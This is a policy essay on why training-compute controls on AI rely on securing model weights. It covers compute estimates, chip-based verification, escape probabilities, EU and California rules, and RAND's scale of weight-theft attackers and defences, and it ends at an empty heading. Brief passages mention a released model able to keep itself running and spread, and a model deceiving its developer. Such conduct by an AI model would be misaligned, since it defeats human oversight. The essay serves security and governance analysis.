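# Why controls on AI training depend on keeping model weights secure

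## Training a model, copying it and running it

Controls on AI training are rules under which governments monitor, license or ban the largest computing jobs that produce artificial intelligence models. Those jobs are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that they often need thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Some proposals would control only training, and not the much smaller machines that can run a finished model. But a finished model is a computer file, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it without doing the controlled job, so what the rules achieve depends on who has the file. How much that matters depends on what it costs to make a model, compared with copying and running one.

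### Weights, training and inference

The models in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and each connection between two units multiplies the number passing along it by another number, called a weight. Many papers call the weights parameters. The largest models have trillions of them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, describes how the developer feeds the network examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when the network makes mistakes. No engineer chooses the weights' values. The weights store whatever the network has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with openly published weights, points out that other people who have the weights can therefore reuse the model and adapt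 it to their own ends.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the network works through trillions of tokens and predicts each one from those before it, while the algorithm corrects the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on selected examples and rewards it for good answers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

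Inference means using the trained model, whose weights now stay fixed. The network takes in a user's text, computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Most people use a model only through a website or a programming interface, which sends their text to the developer's computers and returns an answer. The weights stay on those computers. Training happens once per model, but the total cost of inference grows with every use, and it grows faster for "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

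### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure the size of a computing job by the total FLOP it requires, and the speed of a chip by the FLOP it performs each second, written FLOP/s.

The usual estimates for language models come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how performance improves with size. Take a model with N weights. When a token passes through the network, each weight multiplies one number, and the network adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so

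inference ≈ 2N FLOP per token.

Training includes this forward pass and then adds a backward one. Starting from the error in the prediction, the algorithm works back through the layers. In each layer it calculates how the error depends on the weights, and also how it depends on the numbers that entered the layer, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N and the total comes to 6N per token. For a training text of D tokens,

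training ≈ 6ND FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues leave several things out of this count, most of them minor. The exception is part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with the earlier ones and so takes more computation as the text gets longer. Their formulas imply that in a standard model whose layers are 7,000 numbers wide, this extra computation equals the whole of the 2N at a text length of about 84,000 tokens. The 2N approximation is therefore good for a short question but too low for a model processing a long book.

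N also has to be read differently for many recent models. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts perform no arithmetic for that token, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, counts only the active weights, which are those that every token uses plus those in the experts selected for the token. The same rule applies to inference, but not to the size of the file, which has to contain every expert.

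The European Commission (2025) already accepts 6ND as an approximation in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether a model exceeds the compute thresholds of the EU's AI Act. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP. A company may instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission asks only for an estimate within 30 per cent, which is more than precise enough here because making a model takes many powers of ten more compute than using it.

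Dividing one formula by the other gives a useful result. If a developer took all the compute of a training run and spent it on inference with the finished model, it would process

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens,

three times as many as the model saw in training. The size of the model cancels out. The figure is an approximation for pre-training, and post-training pushes it up somewhat, because that work adds to the training bill without adding much to D.

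### One model on one server

Suppose a model uses N = 2×10^11 (200 billion) weights for each token and its developer trains it on D = 8.3×10^13 (83 trillion) tokens. Training then takes 6 × 2×10^11 × 8.3×10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. That is a large run but no longer an extreme one. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a summary of the report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

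Suppose someone owns one server that sustains 2.4×10^15 operations a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type of data-centre GPU, would do this at about 30 per cent of the peak speed that the European Commission lists for them. Training the model on this server would take 10^26 ÷ 2.4×10^15 seconds, or about 1,300 years. To finish in a hundred days, a developer would need about 4,800 such servers, or more than 38,000 chips.

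The same server can run the model today, provided it has enough memory for the weights. Each token takes 2N, or 4×10^11 FLOP, so counting only the arithmetic, the machine could process 6,000 tokens a second. Inference on 3D tokens, about 250 trillion, uses as much compute as the training run and would take the server the same 1,300 years. But training is worth nothing until nearly all of it is done, whereas inference is useful from the first answer, and an answer of a thousand tokens uses only about one part in 250 billion of the training compute.

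The memory requirement is a real constraint. Suppose the model has 3 trillion weights, uses 200 billion of them at a time, and stores each weight in half a byte. The file is then 1.5 terabytes. These proportions are realistic. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold 640 gigabytes, less than half of what the example requires. The owner would need newer chips with more memory, or at least nineteen H100s, which in practice means three linked servers. Three servers would still take more than 400 years to train the model.

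Real output is also slower than the arithmetic suggests, because a chip has to fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply anything by them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats the simplest case, a model without experts that works on short texts. The time per token is then whichever is larger of

- pN ÷ B, the time to read the weights, where p is the number of bytes per weight and B the memory bandwidth, meaning the bytes the machine can read in a second;
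- 2Nb ÷ C, the time for the arithmetic, where b is the number of requests the machine handles at once and C its speed in FLOP/s.

Suppose the server in the example reads 25 terabytes a second. For each token it generates for a single user, it must read 200 billion weights, or 100 gigabytes, which takes 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the processors are idle most of the time. A single user gets at most 250 tokens a second, though the processors could handle 6,000. Serving many requests together uses the processors more fully, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all of them. At about 24 simultaneous requests, the reading and the arithmetic take equal time and the machine reaches its total of 6,000 tokens a second. Beyond that point, more requests slow each user down without raising the total. A mixture-of-experts model needs more requests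 to fill the machine, because different tokens use different experts and the chips have to read more of the file.

Adding chips helps up to a point, because each chip then reads a smaller share of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and Erdil shows that past a certain number of chips, the time lost waiting exceeds the time saved. As a check on the theory, Erdil cites roughly 150 tokens a second for the fastest conventional service offering Meta's Llama 3 70B in 2024. That is much faster than anyone reads, but far below the limit that arithmetic alone would set.

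FLOP are therefore a good measure of a training run but a poorer measure of how much inference a stock of chips can support. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What a copy costs

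A 1.5-terabyte file (1.2×10^13 bits) takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second line at full rate, or about three and a half hours with the usual overhead. Many offices and some homes have lines this fast. The file also fits on a portable drive. Most downloadable models are no bigger than that file. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte.

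The copy is exact, so it performs as well as the original on the same hardware, and the person who made it got it without using the 10^26 FLOP. The formula 6ND understates what they saved, because the developer also paid for salaries, data collection, exploratory research and discarded experiments, and the weights contain the benefit of that work. The European Commission tells companies not to count exploratory research or discarded experiments as part of a model's training compute.

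Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Chips are rivalrous because the time a GPU spends on one company's job is unavailable for another's. They are also scarce. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a price of $34,000 for an H100 at its 2022 release, so the 38,000 chips in the example would have cost about $1.3 billion. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. The heads of most major AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can get.

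Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and the owner may not notice that the copy exists. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through computing hardware because trained models, like data and algorithms, are intangible and easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and a government can keep people from getting them. Developers who do not publish their models also keep outsiders from getting the weights, but they rely entirely on the security around the file. With chips, the difficulty of making more also helps restrict access.

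In Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* (2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call the combination of expensive training and cheap copying "train once, deploy many". A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, which justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. They say that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while running one instance of it takes a few dozen. Barnett says running an instance takes only a few. The lower figure suits smaller models and chips with more memory. The nineteen H100s in the example fall between the two figures.

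Erdil and Besiroglu also express the idea mathematically. Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it. They assume that output doubles when I doubles, since twice the chips can run twice as many copies. They also assume that a developer who uses x times less training compute can get the same output by using x^c times as much inference compute. Together these assumptions make output proportional to I × T^c. Their earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a company that doubles both T and I gets four times the output.

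They use this formula to argue about economic growth, but it also describes the position of someone who has copied the weights. Anyone who copies the file gets the factor T^c. If c is 1, a chip that runs a model with ten times the training compute does ten times as much useful work, whether or not the chip's owner paid for the training. Epoch AI expects the trade between training and inference to hold over a few powers of ten at most, so the formula may not apply beyond that range. The holder of the weights must still supply the other factor, I, by finding separate chips and memory for each additional copy that runs at the same time.

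## How training controls work and why they presuppose secure weights

A training-only regime monitors, licenses or bans large training runs but does not restrict the hardware on which people run finished models. It relies on the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. In the earlier example, a developer needed more than 38,000 chips to train a model in a hundred days, but could run it on nineteen of the same chips. A government has a reasonable chance of finding every group of 38,000 chips on its territory, but very little chance of finding every group of nineteen.

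### From chips to training runs

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make AI chips a good thing to regulate. Chips in large numbers are detectable: the paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres in 2023 with more than 100 megawatts of power, the type on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can keep other people from using them, if need be by unplugging them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up how fast they are. And a handful of companies supply them. The paper also rates training data and the finished model on these properties:

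| | AI chips | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | High |

The trained model's one high rating is less useful than it looks, because anyone who has a copy can supply more. Only a few tens of organisations produce the original frontier models, but that small number stops mattering once someone else has a copy. The medium rating for excludability also hides a difference between chips and weights. A company can easily expel hackers from its chips once it notices them, as Sastry and colleagues point out, but hackers who have copied the weights still have them.

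A training-only regime begins by tracking chips. Manufacturers and distributors report their sales, and a registry records where each chip ends up. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of 35 measures that governments might use. It finds no technical hurdle to following shipments or having inspectors count the chips in a data centre. Chips that report their own location were much further off and had no functional prototypes in 2025.

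The authorities then have to find the relevant clusters. A cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to work on one job. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, and new chips would go only to those centres.

A compute threshold determines which jobs on those clusters need attention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains that training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, an inspector can verify it afterwards, and more of it generally means a more capable model, though particular abilities improve unevenly. The article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer examination, because compute does not directly measure danger.

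*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Barnett's plan builds on, proposes two thresholds. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The eight-GPU server in the earlier example would take about 48 days to reach the lower threshold and 13 years to reach the upper one. The largest runs in 2025 probably used a hundred times the upper threshold, so the ban would keep new runs well below the current scale.

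The next step is to check what a cluster has been doing. This is difficult because permitted and forbidden training runs use the same hardware and look the same from outside. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tell them apart. Software built into each chip would occasionally save whatever part of the network's weights was in the chip's memory. The weights at any moment result from all the training up to then, so the saved fragments serve as a fingerprint of the run. The developer would separately keep a transcript of every run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.

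Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the weights saved on them, and ask the developer for the matching training transcripts. The inspectors and the developer would then check together that training according to the transcript produces the saved weights. To protect trade secrets, the inspectors would work with hashes where possible. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered.

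Random sampling makes this practical. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip in the run has saved a fragment, and inspectors examine 100 chips chosen at random from the whole stock, the chance that they miss the run is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

A valid transcript shows how much compute and what kind of data a run used, and inspectors can also test the resulting model. A government can base any rule it chooses on these facts. It might require developers only to report large runs, require approval for them, or ban some. Sastry and colleagues also discuss preventive controls, such as physical limits on the networking between chips, or an arrangement in which a large run can go ahead only if several parties consent.

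Shavit acknowledges that the design does not cover what happens to a model after training. Once someone has trained a dangerous model in breach of the rules, other people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs. Shavit calls preventing that spread a major challenge and "beyond the scope of this work". The concern there is illegal models, but copies of a legal one are just as hard to detect. The design also adds to the number of copies, because the developer has to store the saved fragments and the intermediate weights until the inspectors have finished with them. The developer would have to guard that storage as carefully as the model itself.

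Shavit's precedent is the inspection of nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so inspectors check how countries use them, much as Shavit's inspectors would check the use of chips. The comparison works less well for what the machines produce, because an inspector can discover a theft of uranium by measuring what is left, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the developer's file intact.

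### Why regulate training if the danger lies in use?

Most safety laws regulate the sale or use of products. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI, but give two reasons why these would not prevent the worst harms. One is that nobody can reliably find every running copy of a model, because copies are so easy to run and share. The other is that hackers or a disloyal employee could steal weights that the developer keeps private and give them to a criminal group or hostile state, which would largely ignore the law.

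The other reason is that the harm a model does may have little to do with how widely people use it. If someone uses a model once to design a new pathogen, the design can spread to people who have never used the model. A regulator that watched only the big deployments, or only the ones connected to power grids and other critical systems, could miss that use. So Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate development, and that compute is the most practical thing to track.

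This is a good argument for stopping a model that nobody should have, because if nobody trains it, there are no copies to find. It is a weaker argument for letting selected developers train such a model under supervision, because copies then exist, with all the problems that made use impossible to police. Training is controlled because copies are hard to find, which is also why the control stops working once a permitted model gets out. Sastry and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are readily available.

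### The argument, premise by premise

The case that a training-only regime depends on secure weights has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To get a frontier model, a person must either carry out a large training run or obtain the weights from someone who has.
2. The regime can find large training runs and stop those it does not allow.
3. Anyone who gets access to the weights can copy them cheaply, outsiders cannot tell, and the copy works as well as the original.
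4. The regime does not restrict the hardware that people need to run a copy.
5. Therefore the regime controls who has a frontier model only while the weights stay with the developers it supervises.

Training a frontier model always takes a large run, but the compute needed to reach any particular capability falls over time as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that researchers estimate algorithmic progress for language models to be equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, something that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about five years. Barnett cites estimates of between 3 and 60 times less compute each year, which would shorten the wait to about four years or to little more than one. This is why Barnett's plan also restricts research into algorithms. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised models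 may be dangerous without ever needing much compute. A developer can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, to acquire some of the other model's abilities with less compute. Controls on training cannot work without secure weights, but in all these cases the controls can fail even if every developer protects its weights perfectly.

Whether governments could find and stop large runs depends on how many chips they have lost track of. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes runs easier to find. Smuggled chips, military sites that states do not want to open to inspectors, and techniques for spreading one training run across many small clusters make it harder. Shavit adds that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features by 2023. Together with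 consumer hardware, these unmonitored chips set a minimum size below which the system cannot detect a run. Failures to detect runs also damage the regime, but they do not make secure weights any less important, because actors who cannot train in secret have more reason to steal a model.

The premise about copying is the best supported of the four, because the file is small and a copy is exact. The first qualification is that most people, including most of a developer's staff, never need access to the weights in readable form, and the purpose of weight security is to keep it that way. A developer's own logs may also record a copy that no outsider could detect. The second is that a stolen copy might not be usable. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list the idea of a model that runs only on particular hardware, which would make leaked weights of little use elsewhere, but they give it their lowest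 rating for readiness.

The remaining premise, that the hardware for running a copy is unrestricted, is true by definition in a training-only regime. In practice, a registry set up to find training clusters would also show who owns enough chips to run a model on a very large scale, a point Sastry and colleagues make about compute governance in general. Someone with escaped weights, meaning weights held outside the supervised developers, could run one or a few copies without attracting attention. Running ten thousand at once would take so many chips that the authorities might well notice.

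The conclusion therefore holds most firmly for small-scale use, and how much it matters depends on what a small-scale user can do. A few copies of the model may be enough to help someone make a pathogen, but a rival country that wants to automate much of its economy or armed forces needs large numbers of chips as well as the weights, so controls on chips still slow it down.

The conclusion also applies only to who has existing models. Someone who has stolen a model still cannot use nineteen chips to train its successor by the usual method. But Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms through inference alone. Its escape would weaken the threshold, because better algorithms would let people train dangerous models with fewer chips.

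### Licensing and prohibition

A training-only regime can either license approved developers to train dangerous models under conditions or prohibit everyone from training them. These two versions depend on secure weights to very different degrees.

Under licensing, weights must be secure all the time. Shavit mentions stronger protection against theft as one condition a government could set for approving a training run. This protection has to start with the first intermediate version that would be useful to a thief, continue after the run, and cover every data centre that serves the model to customers. It can end only when the model is no longer dangerous for others to have, for instance because society has built defences against it. A regulator can withdraw a licence and stop the next training run, but cannot withdraw a copy that somebody else already holds. Each new licence also creates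 another set of weights to protect. In an international regime, every country depends on the least secure licensed developer in any of the others.

Under prohibition, there should be no dangerous weights to protect. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, assuming they are not "catastrophically dangerous". That term covers models that can directly cause catastrophic harm, models that can substantially help to develop such models, and models that someone could modify into either. If no existing model fits that description, stealing one hurts the company that made it but does little harm to the regime. Secure weights then matter only if somebody breaks the ban or a model from before the ban turns out to be dangerous.

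A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would leave existing models trained with a hundred times that compute as the most powerful that anyone could legally use. Their weights would become more valuable because no competitor could legally train a replacement, and people would keep finding new uses for them. If one of those uses proved catastrophic, the training ban would not help. Governments would have to rely on the companies' security for the weights, which may have been designed only to prevent ordinary commercial theft.

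The timing of a ban therefore matters. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, in which world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and has already done substantial harm. The plan strictly limits training compute, but it also needs developers to keep the most capable existing models secure and unpublished, and it may need limits on how people run them. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. A late ban has the same problem as licensing, because dangerous weights already exist and someone has to keep them secure.

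The same paper compares this plan with four others and finds that limiting access to models through security and restricting the publication of weights are essential for most of them. It rates the security of weights as needing significant effort before governments could rely on it. Defining a compute threshold gets the top rating because it faces no technical obstacle. A government that introduced the measures in order of readiness would therefore have rules on training before it could be confident that the resulting weights were safe from theft.

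### Why governments cannot undo the training of a dangerous model

In August 2026, Barnett listed fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. They fall into four groups. Governments could lose track of chips or become unable to monitor them. Compute thresholds could stop working, for example because algorithms improve. Someone could train or release a catastrophically dangerous model. And restraint could become politically impossible, perhaps because societies had come to depend on AI or because the major powers refused to let each other's inspectors in.

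Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each development, rating four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last five include all three in the group about dangerous models: training one, releasing one, and releasing one that can keep itself running and spread without human help. The other two are progress in algorithms and the arrival of new, more efficient methods. All five concern information that others can copy. By contrast, Barnett thinks governments could, with great political effort, still deal with chips in hidden facilities.

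Some of the fifteen could also cause others. Barnett marks eight of the others as possible direct causes of the training of a dangerous model, and that training as a possible direct cause of a release. A failure that begins with hardware, such as chip smuggling, can therefore become a problem with weights, and finding the chips will no longer solve it.

Barnett argues that if a developer were made to delete a forbidden model, nobody could prove the deletion to a suspicious rival. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many checkpoints, intermediate versions the developer can return to if something goes wrong. The developer can wipe every copy it knows of and show inspectors the empty disks, but the inspectors still have to take its word that no other disk holds a copy.

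Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Tamper-proof records of the whole training run would help, but Barnett doubts they would be enough. An attacker can sometimes work out what a chip is processing from physical side effects such as its power consumption, and might extract weights this way without the extraction appearing in the records. The attacker may be the developer itself, which has the machines in its own building.

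Barnett says that after a single serious violation of a ban, the authorities would have to monitor how the developer uses its chips and keep watching for attempts to move the weights elsewhere. Even this might be too late, because someone could have copied the weights before the monitoring began. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but it would be extremely difficult to confirm that they had succeeded. If the model was small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, which Barnett considers very likely, preventing its use could become effectively impossible.

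This argument is strongest between rival states, which need proof and have reason to doubt each other. Inside one country, a government can question employees, search buildings and prosecute people who lie, and it may accept less than certainty. Barnett acknowledges that the plan is meant for governments that want high assurance.

### The chance that nothing escapes

Under licensing, every developer has to keep its weights secure in every year. Suppose that five developers each have a dangerous model, and that each has a 5 per cent chance per year of an escape by any route. If these chances are independent, the probability of no escape in three years is

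(1 − 0.05)^(5 × 3) = 0.95^15 ≈ 0.46, or 46 per cent.

So it is slightly more likely than not that at least one model escapes. Each developer has an 86 per cent chance of going three years without an escape, and might reasonably think its security is good.

The 5 per cent risk is only an illustration, and the result changes greatly with it. The chance of no escape is 86 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but 21 per cent if it is 10 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of no escape, each developer would have to keep its yearly risk to about 0.7 per cent. The number of developers affects the result just as much. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security rules for advanced models assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would have to follow them. With 15 companies and a yearly risk of 5 per cent, the chance of three years without an escape is 10 per cent.

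Nobody knows how likely model weights are to be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft up to December 2025, but this is only limited reassurance. Even if every theft became public, five developers that each faced a 5 per cent yearly risk would have almost a 50 per cent chance of going three years without one. A thief who wants to use a model in secret also has a strong reason not to publicise the theft.

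Independence here means that an escape from one developer does not change the chance of an escape from another, and that an escape in one year does not change the chance of one in the next. Neither assumption is realistic. Developers buy similar chips and run much of the same software, so one undiscovered flaw could expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, all five lose their weights in the same year or none does. The chance of no escape in three years is then 0.95^3, or 86 per cent, but a failure releases five models instead of one.

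Uncertainty about the risk also raises the chance of no escape. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent for every developer or 9 per cent for every developer. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance of no escape rises to 55 per cent. Dependence between the developers' risks can also lower that chance, for instance if attackers who fail against one developer move on to the next. The effect within a year is small, because five risks of 5 per cent can add up to at most 25 per cent. Over three independent years, that leaves at least a 42 per cent chance of no escape.

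The calculation also holds the risk constant over time. In practice, the risk might rise if attackers improve faster than defenders, or fall if one publicised theft frightens the other developers into better security. Escapes accumulate in either case, because improving security in the third year has no effect on a copy that escaped in the first.

### Legal duties to secure weights

The European Union and California both use compute thresholds to decide which developers have to think about securing their weights, though neither licenses training runs. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a guide for companies, describes that threshold as under review.

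Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not specify what is adequate. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, and those that do not must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

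The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with these models, is much more specific. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". This list does not name foreign intelligence services, so the company largely decides whether to expect them. The company must also report to the EU's AI Office how far its measures match recognised guidance, such as the RAND Corporation's report on securing weights, which grades protection by the strength of the attacker it can withstand.

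The chapter then lists measures for weights that the company has not released. The company must keep a register of every device and location that stores them, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and set up alerts for when someone copies them to a device outside its control. It must also limit how many people can reach the weights directly and run background checks on employees and contractors who might. If the weights get out in a serious breach, the company must send a first report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. An exception covers any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

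The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and both endings matter for a regime that controls only training. The chapter protects weights against unauthorised release, but the developer can still choose to publish them if it has judged the risks acceptable. Barnett says no outsider can verify secure deletion. The company's own register makes it easier to find and destroy every authorised copy, which is probably enough for a regulator who trusts the company, but a rival government would also want to know about copies that were never in the register.

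The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a higher threshold and requires less. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and imposes its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company, but the law sets no minimum standard for that security. Developers may also remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, although they must describe and justify what they remove.

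California's reporting rules are weaker too. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of the weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer. A developer could therefore know that a foreign government had copied its weights and, if nobody had yet been harmed, have no duty under this rule to report it.

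## Theft of weights

Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that lets inspectors check every large cluster. One state licenses a developer to train a dangerous model, and the other state's intelligence service steals a copy of the weights. Inspectors who later visit the second state's data centres find no unlicensed training run, because that state got the model without breaking any rule on training.

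Shavit's inspections could still catch a state that ran a stolen model on inspected chips, because those chips might save fragments of weights for which the state had no training transcript. But running a single copy takes so few chips that a state could easily hide them from inspectors. The theft itself leaves traces only in the victim's records of who opened the file and how much data left the building. Inspectors looking for training runs have no reason to read those records, and the victim may miss the signs too. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, such as states, go undiscovered for years.

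### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's report, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, is the standard guide to protecting weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. Four of the categories concern ordinary computer security:

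- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main defences, for instance through a less secure copy that someone forgot about.

A fifth category covers weaknesses specific to AI systems. The remaining four cover access to protected networks and signals, physical entry, suppliers, and people whom an attacker might bribe or threaten.

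A developer is only about as secure as its weakest category of defence. A company whose software has no known flaws, for example, can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

RAND also divides attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation and defines one security level (SL) for each class. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
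|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with more than a password, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, a record of copies on the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Several people must approve sensitive access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
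| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence service can belong to either of the top two classes of attacker. RAND estimates that leading institutions can carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but even the most capable states mount only a handful at top priority. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends mostly on how much a state wants its weights. Under a training-only regime, a state that could no longer train a frontier model itself would have more reason to make stealing one a top priority. A developer that would otherwise have needed only SL4 could then need SL5.

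The experts also scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker. Eight of the 38 vectors got the lowest score for the three weaker classes but a higher score for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered those eight. Some senior security experts do not know of certain state methods or assume they are impossible.

RAND's claims for the higher levels are weaker than the table might suggest. An SL4 system can "likely" stop "most" standard operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. A system that stops 95 per cent of operations has only about a 60 per cent chance of stopping ten independent attempts in a row, so a developer whose weights many states want to steal needs a much higher success rate against each attempt.

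Most of the analysis also assumes that the thief is foreign. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services use force or covert operations at home. RAND's list of attack vectors includes armed break-in and military takeover. This matters for an international regime because a government that licenses a developer may also be able to take the developer's model for its armed forces, and foreign inspectors would again find no extra training run.

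### What the upper levels involve

Weights are in one respect easier to guard than most secrets, because the file is so large. An engineer can memorise the design of a network but not a terabyte of numbers. Several of RAND's measures therefore limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

The server in the earlier example, which produces 6,000 tokens a second for customers, needs to send out only 24 kilobytes a second, at about 4 bytes of text per token. If hardware held it to that rate, sending out a 1.5-terabyte file would take about two years, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes over an unrestricted 1-gigabit line. The protection weakens as the service grows. A thousand such servers need a combined 24 megabytes a second, which is enough to send out the file in about 17 hours. Customers would get no answers during that time, so monitoring might catch the theft, but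 the limit alone would not prevent it. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it. Even the people who run the machine cannot read the data. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but the weights become readable when the model runs, and a frontier model runs all day. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use.

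The experts differed even more over what would be enough to stop a state. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. These disagreements are hard to settle by experiment because state attackers do not publish their results. The upper levels are informed guesses, so a regulator who made SL4 or SL5 a condition of a licence would still not know how much protection it provided.

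### How secure the leading developers are

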